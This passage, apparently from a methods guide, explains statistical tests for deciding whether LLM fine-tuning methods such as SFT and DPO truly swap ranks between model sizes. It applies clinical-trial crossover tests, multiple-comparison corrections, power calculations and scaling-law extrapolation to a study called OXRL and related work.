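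Sixteen trials for each of the five OXRL methods would take about 26 GPU-hours at 1.5B and 484 at 7B. At Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is around $1,500, roughly twice the cost of the original study. A much smaller experiment would still be useful. Training just SFT and SimPO at 7B with LoRA, at learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, would take 44 GPU-hours and cost about $130. If SFT caught up with SimPO at a higher rate, the reversal would be a result of the settings.

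## Testing whether two methods really cross

After researchers have tuned two methods fairly and measured the gap between them at each model size, with a standard error, they still have to decide whether the true gap changes sign. Medical statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1980s, with groups of patients in place of model sizes, because a drug that helps some patients and harms others calls for a different decision from one that helps everyone to different degrees. Many of them call a crossover a qualitative interaction.

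### A significant interaction is not a reversal

The ordinary interaction test divides the difference between two gaps by its standard error:

$$z_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{\hat g_1 - \hat g_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard errors of the two gaps. Zhang and Ma (2023), in *Interaction tests with covariate-adaptive randomization*, write out the version for a clinical trial, in which each gap is the average result with the treatment minus the average without it.

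Suppose one method leads another by 2 points at the small size and trails it by 2 at the large one, and each gap has a standard error of 1.3. The gaps differ by 4 points with a standard error of 1.84, so z is about 2.2 (p = 0.03). A paper could report a significant interaction between method and scale and plot two lines that cross, even though each gap is only 1.5 standard errors from zero and the data don't establish which method is better at either size. True gaps of +3 and 0, which involve no reversal, could easily have produced these numbers.

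The interaction can also be significant when the methods don't cross. With gaps of +8 and +3 and the same standard errors, z is 2.7, yet method A is clearly ahead at both sizes. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* describes a large meta-analysis in which the drug tamoxifen helped patients with either of two types of early breast cancer, but helped those with one type more.

*Detecting qualitative interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2009) describes a trial in which the two tests gave different results. Surgeons cooled half of 1,000 patients during operations on burst blood vessels in the brain. Among men, 69% of the cooled patients and 57% of the others recovered well. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%. The interaction between treatment and sex was significant (p = 0.03), but a test for a change of sign gave p > 0.20, because the difference among women was less than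 half a standard error from zero. The trial gave good evidence that the effect of cooling differed between men and women, but hardly any that cooling harmed women.

A related mistake is to conclude that A's advantage disappears with scale because its lead is significant at the small size but not at the large one. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns against the same inference about groups of patients. Suppose A leads by 4 points at the small size and 2 at the large one, each with a standard error of 1.5. Only the 4-point lead is significant. But the difference between the leads is 2 points, with a standard error of about 2.1 if the estimates are independent, so there is no good evidence that A's lead changed.

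### Testing both ends

A reversal consists of two claims, that A beats B at one scale point and that B beats A at the other. The direct test checks each claim with a one-sided test at the 5% level and accepts the reversal only if both succeed:

$$\frac{\hat g_1}{s_1} > 1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\hat g_2}{s_2} < -1.645$$

The two tests don't need a stricter threshold than 5% each, because the study reports a reversal only if both succeed. If there is no reversal in this direction, at least one of the two claims is false, and the study can wrongly report a reversal only if the test of that false claim succeeds, which happens at most 5% of the time. This holds even if the errors at the two sizes are not independent, which matters because both sizes usually answer the same questions. A stricter threshold is usually needed when either success would be enough, since each additional test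 then adds another chance of a false positive.

The actual error rate is often much lower than 5%. If the methods are equal at both sizes and the errors are independent, both tests succeed by chance only 0.25% of the time. The rate approaches 5% only if the methods are equal at one size and A's lead at the other is so large that the test is certain to detect it.

With two scale points, the threshold stays at 1.645 even if the researchers didn't predict which method would win at which scale. Hudson and Shojaie (2020) show in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions* that, for two groups, the standard medical test amounts to checking that the two effects have opposite signs and are both significant. Its p-value is half the probability that a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds the smaller of the two squared z-values, which equals the one-sided p-value of the weaker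 effect. Choosing the pair of methods or the two model sizes after seeing the results does require a correction.

The test of both ends has less power than the interaction test. If the true gaps are +2 and −2 standard errors, it gives a significant result only 41% of the time, compared with 81% for the interaction test. Its threshold of 1.645 assumes that the standard errors are well known. If seed noise is the only noise and is estimated from three runs per method, the threshold rises to 2.13 (from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom).

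### SFT against DPO

Under strict match, SFT leads DPO by 5.3 points at 1.5B and trails by 7.4 at 7B. At 1.5B, the recomputed spreads over three seeds are 0.72 and 0.75 points, so variation between training runs gives the gap a standard error of 0.60. The choice of test items contributes a standard error of 1.94 if the two sets of answers are treated as unpaired. The combined standard error is 2.03, which gives a z of 2.6. Using the pooled spread of 1.46 for both methods, which is probably safer, gives a z of 2.3. Both values exceed the critical value of 1.645.

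At 7B, test items contribute 1.55 points, but the spread between seeds is unknown, so the result depends on what one assumes.

| Assumed seed spread at 7B | Source of the figure | Standard error of the gap | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | DPO at 1.5B | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 1.46 | five methods pooled, 1.5B | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 2.84 | DPO at 3B | 4.3 | 1.7 |

If someone had chosen this one pair before the study, the reversal would pass the test at any spread up to 3.0 points. Every row of the table would therefore pass, though the last would do so only narrowly. A spread of 4.4 points, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured in their Greek reasoning model, would give a z of 1.2.

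As far as the paper shows, nobody chose this pair in advance, and a reader would have noticed a reversal in any of the ten pairs. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of pairs, which gives 0.5% per pair and a threshold of 2.58. At 7B, the test statistic for SFT against DPO exceeds this threshold if the spread is below 1.7 points. At 1.5B, the statistic is 2.60 with the two methods' own spreads, which passes, and 2.32 with the pooled spread, which fails. The reversal is therefore plausible, but it is not established unless there was a reason to single out these two methods beforehand.

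### Many pairs

Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be. Holm's procedure gives the same protection against even one false claim and sometimes accepts more pairs:

1. For each pair that changed order, take the p-value of its weaker end.
2. Sort the pairs from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. Compare the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on.
4. Stop at the first failure and accept only the pairs before it.

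The next table applies this to the OXRL scores, with the pooled spread of 1.46 points at both sizes and unpaired item error.

| Pair | z at 1.5B | z at 7B | p of the weaker end | Holm's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT − SimPO | 6.9 | −3.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0050 |
| SFT − DPO | 2.3 | −2.9 | 0.010 | 0.0056 |
| KTO − SimPO | 5.5 | −2.2 | 0.013 | 0.0063 |
| IPO − SimPO | 6.0 | −1.8 | 0.038 | 0.0071 |

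Each of these four reversals would be significant if its pair were the only one tested. Holm's procedure, which corrects for testing several pairs, accepts the reversal between SFT and SimPO but stops at the one between SFT and DPO, so only the first remains significant. The other five pairs that changed order have p-values of 0.08 or more.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false claims among the claims a study makes, rather than the chance of making any false claim. It would accept the first three pairs. It suits a study that screens many methods for reversals to examine further, but a developer who wants to act on one particular reversal needs Holm's procedure.

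Making fewer comparisons also helps. If the study had stated in advance that it would compare each preference method only with SFT, it would have tested four pairs. The Bonferroni threshold would then have been 2.24, and the SFT and DPO pair would have passed.

Li uses a Bonferroni correction in a side experiment with 20 DPO variants, all at 1.5B. ORPO beat ordinary DPO by 4.1 points (p = 0.013), but the threshold for 19 comparisons was 0.0026, so the lead was not significant. Li applies no such test to the paper's main finding, the change in ranking between model sizes.

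### Winners that were partly lucky

Luck inflates the top method's score, just as it inflates the best trial of a hyperparameter search. Suppose five methods are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points. On average, the top score will be 2.3 points too high and the top method will lead the bottom one by 4.7 points. The lead will exceed 1.645 standard errors of the difference almost half the time. When researchers test the same methods at a larger size, the luck doesn't carry over, and the small-scale winner tends to fall back towards the others.

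Comparing the best and worst small-scale methods is therefore biased at the small scale, but it remains fair at the large scale if the researchers choose the pair before they see the large-scale results. The simplest remedy, as with tuning, is to choose the pair from the first set of small runs and then test it only on runs with new seeds and, ideally, new questions. The claim "worst becomes best" involves selecting the pair on results at both scales, so researchers who make it have to correct for all the possible pairs.

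Another remedy is partial pooling, which pulls each score towards the average of all the methods at that size:

$$\hat\theta_i = \bar y + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(y_i - \bar y)$$

where $y_i$ is the measured score of method i, $\bar y$ the average, $s^2$ the noise variance of one score and $\tau^2$ the variance of the true scores. One estimates τ² by subtracting s² from the variance of the measured scores. At 7B, that variance is 12.9 and the noise variance is about 3.3 (again with a seed spread of 1.46), so τ² is about 9.7 and every gap shrinks by a quarter. SFT then trails DPO by 5.6 points instead of 7.4. At 1.5B, where SimPO's low score makes the methods look very different, gaps shrink by only 7%.

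Taken literally, this model implies a probability of about 98% that SFT and DPO truly reverse. If the seed spread at 7B were 2.84, noise would explain most of the differences between the methods at that size, the gap would shrink to 2.1 points, and the probability would fall to about 81%. The probability therefore depends on the unmeasured spread as much as the z-values did.

That calculation treats the two sizes as unrelated. Bayman and colleagues instead assume that the effects in different groups come from one normal distribution, which draws the estimates towards each other and makes a change of sign unlikely from the start. For the cooling trial, the data raised their probability of a sign change from 31% to 63%. The probability that cooling harmed one sex and brought a medically meaningful benefit to the other fell slightly, from 24% to 22%.

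Zhao, Small and Su (2017) point out in *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* that if the gap varies at all, such models imply that it has the opposite sign somewhere, because a normal distribution always leaves some probability on both sides of zero. The probability of a reversal is therefore meaningful only for the scale points in the study.

### Several scale points

With more than two sizes, one could test every pair of sizes and correct for all of them. Gail and Simon published a single test in 1985 that covers all the groups at once, and it remains the standard one. Let $Q_A$ add up the squared z-values of the scale points at which A is ahead, and $Q_B$ those at which B is ahead:

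$$Q_A = \sum_{i:\,\hat g_i > 0} \left(\frac{\hat g_i}{s_i}\right)^2, \qquad Q_B = \sum_{i:\,\hat g_i < 0} \left(\frac{\hat g_i}{s_i}\right)^2, \qquad Q = \min(Q_A, Q_B)$$

Q is large only if there is strong evidence in both directions. For k scale points, the software documentation in SAS's *Gail-Simon Test for Qualitative Interactions* gives the p-value as

$$p = \sum_{h=1}^{k-1} \binom{k-1}{h}\, 0.5^{\,k-1}\; P(\chi^2_h > Q)$$

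where $\chi^2_h$ is a chi-square variable with h degrees of freedom. Setting p to 0.05 gives these critical values:

| Scale points | Critical value of Q | Standard errors needed if only one size disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.71 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 4.23 | 2.06 |
| 4 | 5.43 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 6.50 | 2.55 |

For SFT minus DPO, with the pooled spread of 1.46 at all four sizes, the calculation runs as follows.

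| Size | Gap | Standard error | Squared z | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | neither |
| 1.5B | +5.3 | 2.3 | 5.4 | SFT |
| 3B | +3.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | SFT |
| 7B | −7.4 | 2.6 | 8.3 | DPO |

Both sums are 8.3, so Q is 8.3, which exceeds the critical value of 5.43 (p = 0.013). If the spread at 7B were 2.84, Q would be 3.0 and p would be 0.17. The tie at 0.5B adds no evidence, but including that size raises the critical value from 4.23 to 5.43. Adding sizes where nobody expects a difference makes a reversal harder to detect.

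The test's result also depends on the metric. *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) reprints one of Gail and Simon's examples, in which one treatment was ahead in one group of patients and behind in three. Measured by the share of patients free of disease after three years, the differences were +0.163, −0.114, −0.047 and −0.151, with standard errors between 0.05 and 0.08. This gives a Q of 4.3 and a p of about 0.09. Measured by relative hazard, which compares how quickly patients relapse or die, Q is 6.5 and p is about 0.03. *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon* (Held) provides a short R function that does the calculation from a list of gaps and standard errors.

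A significant result means that the gap changes sign somewhere among the scale points. Finding where requires the tests of individual sizes.

#### Low power

The Gail and Simon test misses many real crossovers. Boos and colleagues consider a trial with ten centres, large enough to detect the average effect 80% of the time. If the treatment works in eight centres and does harm as large as the average benefit in the other two, the test finds the crossover at most 35% of the time. In one of their simulated patterns, the ordinary tests detected the average effect in 94% of trials and an interaction in 77%, while the Gail and Simon test detected the crossover in only 4%.

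Studies of scale compare fewer groups, but they can also miss a real crossover. With four sizes, if B is truly ahead by two standard errors at the largest size only, the measured gap there exceeds the required 2.33 standard errors just 37% of the time. Boos and colleagues worry that researchers will find a significant interaction, fail to find a significant crossover, and conclude that the variation doesn't matter.

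Another test, the range test, uses only the most extreme gap on each side. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes both tests as biased and not very powerful. Biased means that the probability of detecting some real crossovers is below the test's 5% error rate. For instance, with two model sizes and tiny true gaps of opposite sign, the test detects the crossover only about 0.5% of the time.

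A method by Zhao and colleagues recovers some power. To conclude that A and B cross, a study has to reject both "A never trails" and "B never trails". A scale point where A is far ahead provides no evidence against "A never trails", but it still counts in the correction for multiple tests. The method drops every scale point whose one-sided p-value exceeds a limit such as 0.5, doubles the remaining p-values to compensate, and corrects only for those that remain. In simulations with 100 groups, of which 20 had a positive effect and 80 an equally large negative one, the Gail and Simon test detected the reversal 3% of the time, and a version of the new method about 50%. The gain is smaller with four model sizes. If A is clearly ahead at three of them, the correction for the fourth falls from a factor of four to a factor of two.

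### Where the gap crosses zero

A developer may also want to know the size at which B overtakes A. The simplest model makes the gap a straight line in the logarithm of model size:

$$g(N) = a + b \log_{10} N$$

The line crosses zero at $\log_{10} N = -a/b$. This is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, and the usual "estimate plus or minus two standard errors" can be badly wrong if b may be close to zero. A Fieller interval avoids the problem by collecting every size at which the fitted gap does not differ significantly from zero. With $x = \log_{10} N$, these are the values that satisfy

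$$(\hat a + \hat b x)^2 \le 1.96^2\,(V_a + 2x V_{ab} + x^2 V_b)$$

where $V_a$ and $V_b$ are the variances of the two estimates and $V_{ab}$ is their covariance. The examples below have sizes of 1.5B and 7B and a standard error of 1.3 for each gap.

| Gap at 1.5B | Gap at 7B | z of the slope | Estimated crossing | 95% Fieller interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −5 | 5.4 | 3.2B | 2.4B to 4.4B |
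| +2 | −2 | 2.2 | 3.2B | 0.66B to 16B |
| +5 | +3.5 | 0.8 | 255B | below 0.17B or above 9.9B |
| +2 | −1 | 1.6 | 4.2B | every size |

The interval is bounded only if the slope is significant. If it isn't, the true line may be flat and never cross zero. The data can still rule out a crossing near sizes with a clear winner, as in the third row, or they may not rule out any size, as in the fourth. Boos and colleagues use the same method for the ratio of the spread of treatment effects to their average, and they also get an infinite upper limit when the average may be zero.

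A bounded interval doesn't by itself establish a reversal between the model sizes studied. In the row with gaps of +2 and −2, the example of the misleading interaction, the interval extends beyond both sizes. The crossing might lie below 1.5B or above 7B, in which case one method leads at both sizes.

For SFT and DPO, a line through the gaps at 1.5B and 7B crosses zero at 2.8B. The interval runs from 1.7B to 4.5B if the seed spread is 1.46 at both sizes, and from 1.7B to 10B if the spread at 7B is 2.84. A line always fits two points, so this fit can't show whether a line is the right model. A line through all four sizes fits poorly (p = 0.002), because the gap rises from zero at 0.5B to 5.3 points at 1.5B, stays positive at 3B and then drops to −7.4 at 7B. The slope also just misses significance, which makes the interval unbounded. The prompt at 0.5B and the format failures at 3B may be distorting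 the curve, but these data don't support a precise crossing point.

### Three verdicts

Finding no significant reversal does not show that the order is stable. Hudson and Shojaie explain that nobody can show an effect is exactly zero, because an estimate can never rule out a very small one. With a practical margin m, a study can instead show that any reversal is too small to matter. Each pair of methods then gets one of three verdicts.

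- Reversal established: the test succeeds at both ends in opposite directions, after any correction for the number of pairs, and both measured gaps exceed the margin.
- Order stable beyond the practical margin: the data rule out that the method in the lead ever falls behind by more than the margin.
- Undecided: everything else.

For the stable verdict, let A be the method that is supposed to stay ahead. The test is

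$$\frac{\hat g_i + m}{s_i} > 1.645 \quad\text{at every scale point } i$$

All the tests have to succeed, so again there is no correction for the number of sizes. If the researchers picked A because it led in the same data, a threshold of 1.96 is safer. The verdict means that a developer who picks A will lose no more than m points at any of the sizes tested, not that A is better everywhere. To claim that A is better by at least the margin, one replaces $+m$ with $-m$.

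The same change gives a stricter test of a reversal, in which each method has to win by more than the margin at the end of the scale range where it leads. With a margin of 5 points, SFT against SimPO has z-values of 4.7 and 1.7 and narrowly passes if it is the only pair tested. *bzGailSimon*, another R function for the Gail and Simon test, lets the user set the smallest meaningful difference.

IPO and KTO were the only pair that kept their order, and IPO's 1.1-point lead is far from significant at either size. With a margin of 5 points and the pooled seed spread, however, the stable test gives 2.7 at 1.5B and 2.4 at 7B. If training is no noisier at 7B than at 1.5B, a developer who chose IPO over KTO at 1.5B would lose no more than 5 points at 7B.

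Li's comparison of 20 DPO variants shows why the undecided verdict is necessary. The uncorrected 95% interval for ORPO's lead over ordinary DPO runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points, so with a margin of 5, the data can't settle whether ORPO is better by enough to matter. Li nevertheless concludes that developers can safely use ordinary DPO, because none of the other variants was significantly better.

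For the ten OXRL pairs, again with a 5-point margin, strict match and a seed spread of 1.46 points, the verdicts depend on whether each pair stands alone:

| Verdict | If the pair was the only one | With correction for ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal established | SFT–SimPO, SFT–DPO, KTO–SimPO | SFT–SimPO |
| Order stable beyond the margin | IPO–KTO | none |
| Undecided | the other six | the other nine |

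## How many scales and how many runs

Li's OXRL study covered four model sizes but had only one effective run per method at 7B. Nine of its ten pairwise comparisons were inconclusive after correction for multiple comparisons. More runs at fewer sizes would probably have settled more of them, though whether to add runs or sizes depends on what a study has to show.

### How many sizes

Testing two model sizes is enough to show that the better method at one is worse at the other. A developer who experiments at 1.5B and deploys at 7B may not need to test any others. But two sizes can't show whether the methods' performance gap changed steadily, jumped, or crossed zero more than once between those sizes.

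Checking for a straight trend takes at least three model sizes. If the sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and the trend is straight, the middle gap should equal the average of the outer two. If every gap has a standard error of s, the difference between the middle gap and that average has a standard error of $s\sqrt{1 + 1/4 + 1/4} \approx 1.22s$. With s at 2 points, the middle gap would have to differ from the average by 4.8 points to be significant, so a test with three sizes can detect a sharp bend but can easily miss a gentle one.

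To locate a crossing or predict the winner at an untrained size, researchers need widely spaced model sizes and a held-out size. They fit a line without the held-out size, then compare the gap measured there with the line. Lourie and colleagues expect a few well-separated sizes to be far more informative than many neighbouring ones. In their comparison of normalization layers, they fitted two sizes and held out a third. For predictions, the held-out size should be larger than all the fitted ones, because a size in the middle only tests whether the line holds between the fitted sizes.

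| What the study has to show | Fewest sizes | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The winner differs between two given sizes | 2 | Enough runs at both |
| The gap changes steadily between them | 3 | A middle size with scores well above the floor |
| The size at which the methods cross | 3 | Wide spacing and a held-out size near the estimated crossing |
| The winner beyond the largest size | 3 for a line, 4 for a curve with three constants | A held-out size above the fitted ones |

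OXRL's 3B models were well placed to test the trend between 1.5B and 7B, because the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 3.2B. But their strict scores mostly reflect format failures, and the 0.5B models were given a different kind of prompt. For most purposes, OXRL therefore compares methods at only two sizes, 1.5B and 7B.

### Where to put the sizes

If the gap is a straight line in the logarithm of model size, the variance of its estimated slope is

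$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat b) = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}$$

where $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of one measured gap, $x_i$ is the natural logarithm of the model size at which researchers measured gap i, and $\bar x$ is the average of these logarithms. The formula assumes equal noise at every size. A larger sum in the denominator gives a more precise slope.

One run per method at each of OXRL's four sizes gives a sum of 3.74. Putting two runs at 0.5B and two at 7B instead raises the sum to 6.96 and nearly halves the variance of the slope, but leaves no way to check the shape of the trend. With six runs per method, a compromise is to put two at each end and two in the middle, which gives a sum of 6.96, compared with 10.4 for three at each end.

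Widening the range of model sizes often takes less compute than adding runs. One run per method at 1.5B and one at 7B give a sum of 1.19, while one at 0.5B and one at 7B give 3.48. Extending the range down to 0.5B therefore helps almost as much as tripling the number of runs, and a 0.5B run took Li only four minutes. This works only if the smallest models can do the task, answer the same prompts as the larger models, and have results that fall on the same line.

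### How many runs at each end

To establish a reversal, each method has to lead by more than 1.645 standard errors at its own end of the range. With n runs per method, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. For the test at one end to succeed 90% of the time, the true gap g has to be 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors. Solving for n gives the number of runs per method at each end:

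$$n = \frac{2\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2\,\sigma^2}{g^2}$$

With a seed deviation of 2 points and a true gap of 3 points, n is 7.6, so the study needs 8 runs of each method at each size, or 32 runs for two methods at two sizes. The study's power, the chance that both tests succeed, is 0.9², or about 81% (slightly more after rounding up to 8). If the researchers also have to estimate σ from the same runs, power falls to about 79%, but a ninth run of each method at each size more than makes up for that.

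| Standard deviation between seeds | True gap of 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (similar to OXRL at 1.5B) | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 39 | 18 | 7 |
| 4.4 (the Greek reasoning model) | 83 | 37 | 14 |

Comparing more methods requires more runs. Testing all ten pairs among five methods with a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 1.645 to 2.58. Detecting a 3-point gap when the standard deviation across seeds is 2 points then requires 14 runs per method at each size. Five methods at two sizes need 140 runs, compared with 32 for a single pair. A study with a small budget should therefore choose one pair in advance.

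Researchers also don't have to split the runs evenly, because runs at 1.5B take far fewer GPU-hours than runs at 7B. With 16 runs per method at 1.5B and 6 at 7B, the power is still about 83%, but two methods that train as fast as SFT did in OXRL would take about 74 GPU-hours instead of 92. The extra runs at 1.5B make detection there almost certain, which offsets the lower chance of detection at 7B.

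#### Adding the test items

The formula so far covers only noise from training, so it suits claims about one fixed list of questions. A claim about similar questions in general also has to allow for the standard error from test items, $s_{\text{item}}$, which more runs don't reduce:

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2}{(g/2.927)^2 - s_{\text{item}}^2}$$

If two methods disagree on 10% of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, $s_{\text{item}}$ is about 0.87 points, and the number of runs for a 3-point gap rises from 8 to about 27. If they disagree on more than about 14%, the denominator is negative and no number of runs is enough. With 5,000 problems and 10% disagreement, 10 runs would do. (These figures are slightly pessimistic, because some of the disagreement comes from the training runs and averages out.)

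A common mistake in planning is to assume a true gap equal to the practical margin. The measured gap then exceeds the margin only half the time at each end of the scale range, and only a quarter of the time at both ends, however many runs the study has.

### What five seeds could detect in OXRL

Li gives a power calculation for the side experiment with 20 DPO variants at 1.5B, but not for the change in ranking between sizes. According to that calculation, five seeds per variant give 80% power to detect a difference of at least 1 point, or a Cohen's d of 0.8 (the difference divided by the standard deviation of a single run).

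A t-test with five runs on each side has 80% power only if d is at least about 2. At Li's corrected significance threshold of 0.0026, d has to be at least about 3.4. The table converts d to points by multiplying it by DPO's standard deviation of 2.27.

| True difference from DPO | Power at the 5% level | Power at the corrected level |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.8 (1.8 points) | 20% | 2% |
| d = 2.0 (4.6 points) | 80% | 26% |
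| d = 3.4 (7.7 points) | over 99% | 80% |

Equating 1 point with 0.8 standard deviations implies a standard deviation of 1.25 points, but the median standard deviation across the 20 variants is 2.2 points. A 1-point lead over DPO is therefore a d of about 0.44, which a test with five seeds would detect about 9% of the time without the correction and less than 1% of the time with it. These figures may be too high, because the identical final losses suggest that some of the repeated runs were not independent.

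Li concludes that none of the variants beats DPO and that changes to the loss function have a negligible effect of about 1 point. The data support a much weaker conclusion, that no variant is likely to beat DPO by 8 points or more. Smaller improvements could easily have gone undetected. The top five variants each averaged between 2.4 and 4.1 points more than DPO, and two of them, ORPO and DPOP, would have differed significantly from it in an uncorrected test. The only significant difference was for SimPO, which scored 11.5 points below DPO, a gap large enough to detect with five seeds.

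Li also argues that tuning would probably not change the conclusion, because no variant won significantly even though the leading one had a d above 2. But when an effect that large fails to reach significance, it is a sign of low power, so the result doesn't show that the methods are nearly equal.

The experiment doesn't establish that ORPO is better either. Each average over five runs has a standard error of about 1 point, so the best of 19 equally good variants would score about 1.8 points too high by luck. If ORPO and DPOP truly lead by 4 points, eight new runs each of ORPO, DPOP and DPO would give about 85% power for each comparison and cost around $20. If half of the observed lead was luck, each method would need about 25 runs, for a total of around $70. Detecting a 1-point lead at Li's corrected threshold would take about 155 runs per variant.

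### Predicting beyond the largest size

The standard error of a fitted gap at log size $x_*$ is

$$\sigma_g\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_* - \bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}}$$

where n is the number of measured gaps. With one gap at each of OXRL's four sizes, this is $0.82\sigma_g$ at 7B and $1.91\sigma_g$ at 70B, about 2.3 times as much. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the predicted gap at 70B has a standard error of about 5.4 points, and its 95% interval extends almost 11 points in each direction. This calculation takes for granted that the gap continues along the same line.

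Lourie and colleagues break such a prediction down into the influence of each measurement, which they call its leverage. An error of 1 point in the gap measured at 7B shifts the prediction for 70B by 1.4 points. The same error at 0.5B shifts it by 1.1 points in the opposite direction, while an error at 1.5B has almost no effect. The smallest and largest models measured therefore need the most reliable measurements.

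A line fitted to the gap between SFT and DPO at all four sizes predicts that DPO will lead by about 8 points at 70B. Without the 0.5B models, the predicted lead grows to 25.5 points. For a lead that large, SFT would have to score below 75% at 70B, less than it scored at 7B, even if DPO got every problem right.

#### Curves instead of rankings

Unlike a ranking at one small size, a curve fitted to several sizes could in principle anticipate a crossover. In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues tested whether this advantage helps in practice. They first fitted the loss L as a function of training compute C, then accuracy as an S-shaped function of the loss:

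$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E, \qquad \text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

The other letters are constants that they estimated separately for each training corpus. They tried eight versions, which varied in the number of constants, the number of fitting steps (one or two), and whether early checkpoints were included. Each prediction used at least three model sizes, the minimum for these fits. None of the eight gave better decisions than ranking at a single model size with the same compute.

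The size of the errors may explain this. Even with every size below 1B in the fit, the five best versions missed the 1B accuracy by 2.6 to 3.2 points on average. If the errors for two corpora were unrelated, the predicted gap between them would be off by about 4 points, but the errors are probably partly shared, and the shared part would cancel. The worst version, which had separate terms for parameters and tokens, missed by 65 points, presumably because the two always grew together in these experiments and no fit could separate their effects. Fitting a curve also requires several training runs per candidate, and the same compute could train a single larger model instead.

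#### When the winner depends on an assumption

Lourie and colleagues found a prediction that reverses with one assumption about the curves. In their comparison of pre-norm and post-norm transformers, they described the loss of each as

$$L(p, d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

where p is the number of parameters and d the amount of training data. The irreducible error ε is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. As models grow, the other two terms shrink, so far beyond the data the predicted winner is simply the architecture with the lower estimate of ε.

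The fitted curves predict that post-norm will eventually win if each architecture has its own ε, but that pre-norm will stay ahead if both share one. Lourie and colleagues fitted both versions to models with 4M and 34M parameters, and the two predicted the results of held-out 134M models about equally well. Testing at four times the largest fitted size therefore couldn't show which assumption was right, even with at least 128 configurations per architecture at each size.

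Adding runs improves the estimates only slowly. Lourie and colleagues also compared separate estimates of one scaling law, each based on 128 runs at 4M, 8M, 17M and 34M. The estimates agreed near the data but gave very different values of ε, so the researchers base their preference for pre-norm mainly on results within the range they measured.

Alignment studies face the same difficulty when they predict accuracy, because two methods may level off at different ceilings, and small models reveal little about either ceiling. If the predicted winner depends on whether the methods share a ceiling, the study should report the predictions for both a shared ceiling and separate ones, and leave the winner undecided.

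### Why better measurements at the small size are not enough

*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) gives a clear example of a true reversal. Wang and Kanamori asked how many times a model should train on a scarce set of 100 million tokens, mixed with ordinary web text at a fixed ratio of four to one. They trained models of 35M, 50M and 80M parameters to completion at each repetition count and measured the loss on new text in nats, a unit of prediction error.

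On text derived from Wikipedia, 36 passes beat 24 by 0.064 nats at 35M but lost by 0.139 nats at 80M. Both gaps are more than 20 standard errors from zero, so seed noise can't explain the reversal. On mathematics and code, 16 passes beat 8 by only 0.007 nats at 50M and lost by 0.104 at 80M. This reversal is less certain because the lead at 50M was only about 1.5 standard errors, assuming seeds varied as much at 50M as at 80M.

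Wang and Kanamori split the gap at the large size into two parts:

$$g(N_{\text{large}}) = g(N_{\text{small}}) + \text{change in the gap}$$

For the Wikipedia text, the loss with 24 passes fell by 0.100 nats between 35M and 80M, while the loss with 36 passes rose by 0.103. The gap between them therefore changed by 0.203 nats, more than three times the 0.064-nat lead at 35M. More runs at 35M would have measured that lead more precisely but given no information about how the gap changes with scale.

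Wang and Kanamori also prove a general version. If every loss estimate at the small size is within ζ of the true loss, the apparent winner's true loss is at most 2ζ above the lowest among the candidates at that size. At the large size, the gap can be up to 2ζ plus the difference between the candidates' largest and smallest changes in loss between the two sizes. Perfect measurements would remove only the 2ζ.

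Extrapolating from the best repetition count at each model size also failed. On mathematics and code, the best counts were 12 at 35M and 16 at 50M, and a line through them predicted 24 at 80M, where the best measured count was 8. Wang and Kanamori had more success with the full loss curves. For each repetition count, they regressed its distance from the best count on the logarithm of model size, then kept the three counts with the smallest predicted distance. They fixed these shortlists for medical papers and court decisions before training any 520M models, and both contained the best of the seven counts they tested. Shortlisting the three best counts at 80M instead would have raised the loss by 0.21 nats on medical papers and 0.66 nats on court decisions.

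This success has three caveats. A fixed list of 8, 12 and 32 passes did equally well at 520M, so the experiments don't show that the regression was necessary. Wang and Kanamori also used one learning rate for every count and every size, so tuning it might have moved the crossings. Finally, neighbouring repetition counts behave alike because they lie along a single scale, but alignment methods have no such order.

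A simplified version of the shortlist, without the seed resampling that Wang and Kanamori used, would have failed on OXRL. Four methods have strict-match scores at 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B. SimPO trailed the best of them by 7.9, 15.7 and 11.5 points at those sizes, so the regression predicts a gap of about 16 points at 7B. The predicted ranking is SFT, KTO, DPO, SimPO, which is the reverse of the measured order at 7B, and a shortlist of three would have dropped SimPO, the winner. The reversal may be due to scale, format failures at 3B or the switch to LoRA. Runs at the three smaller sizes could not have anticipated it, so finding the best method at 7B requires runs at 7B.

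### A complete design for 500 GPU-hours

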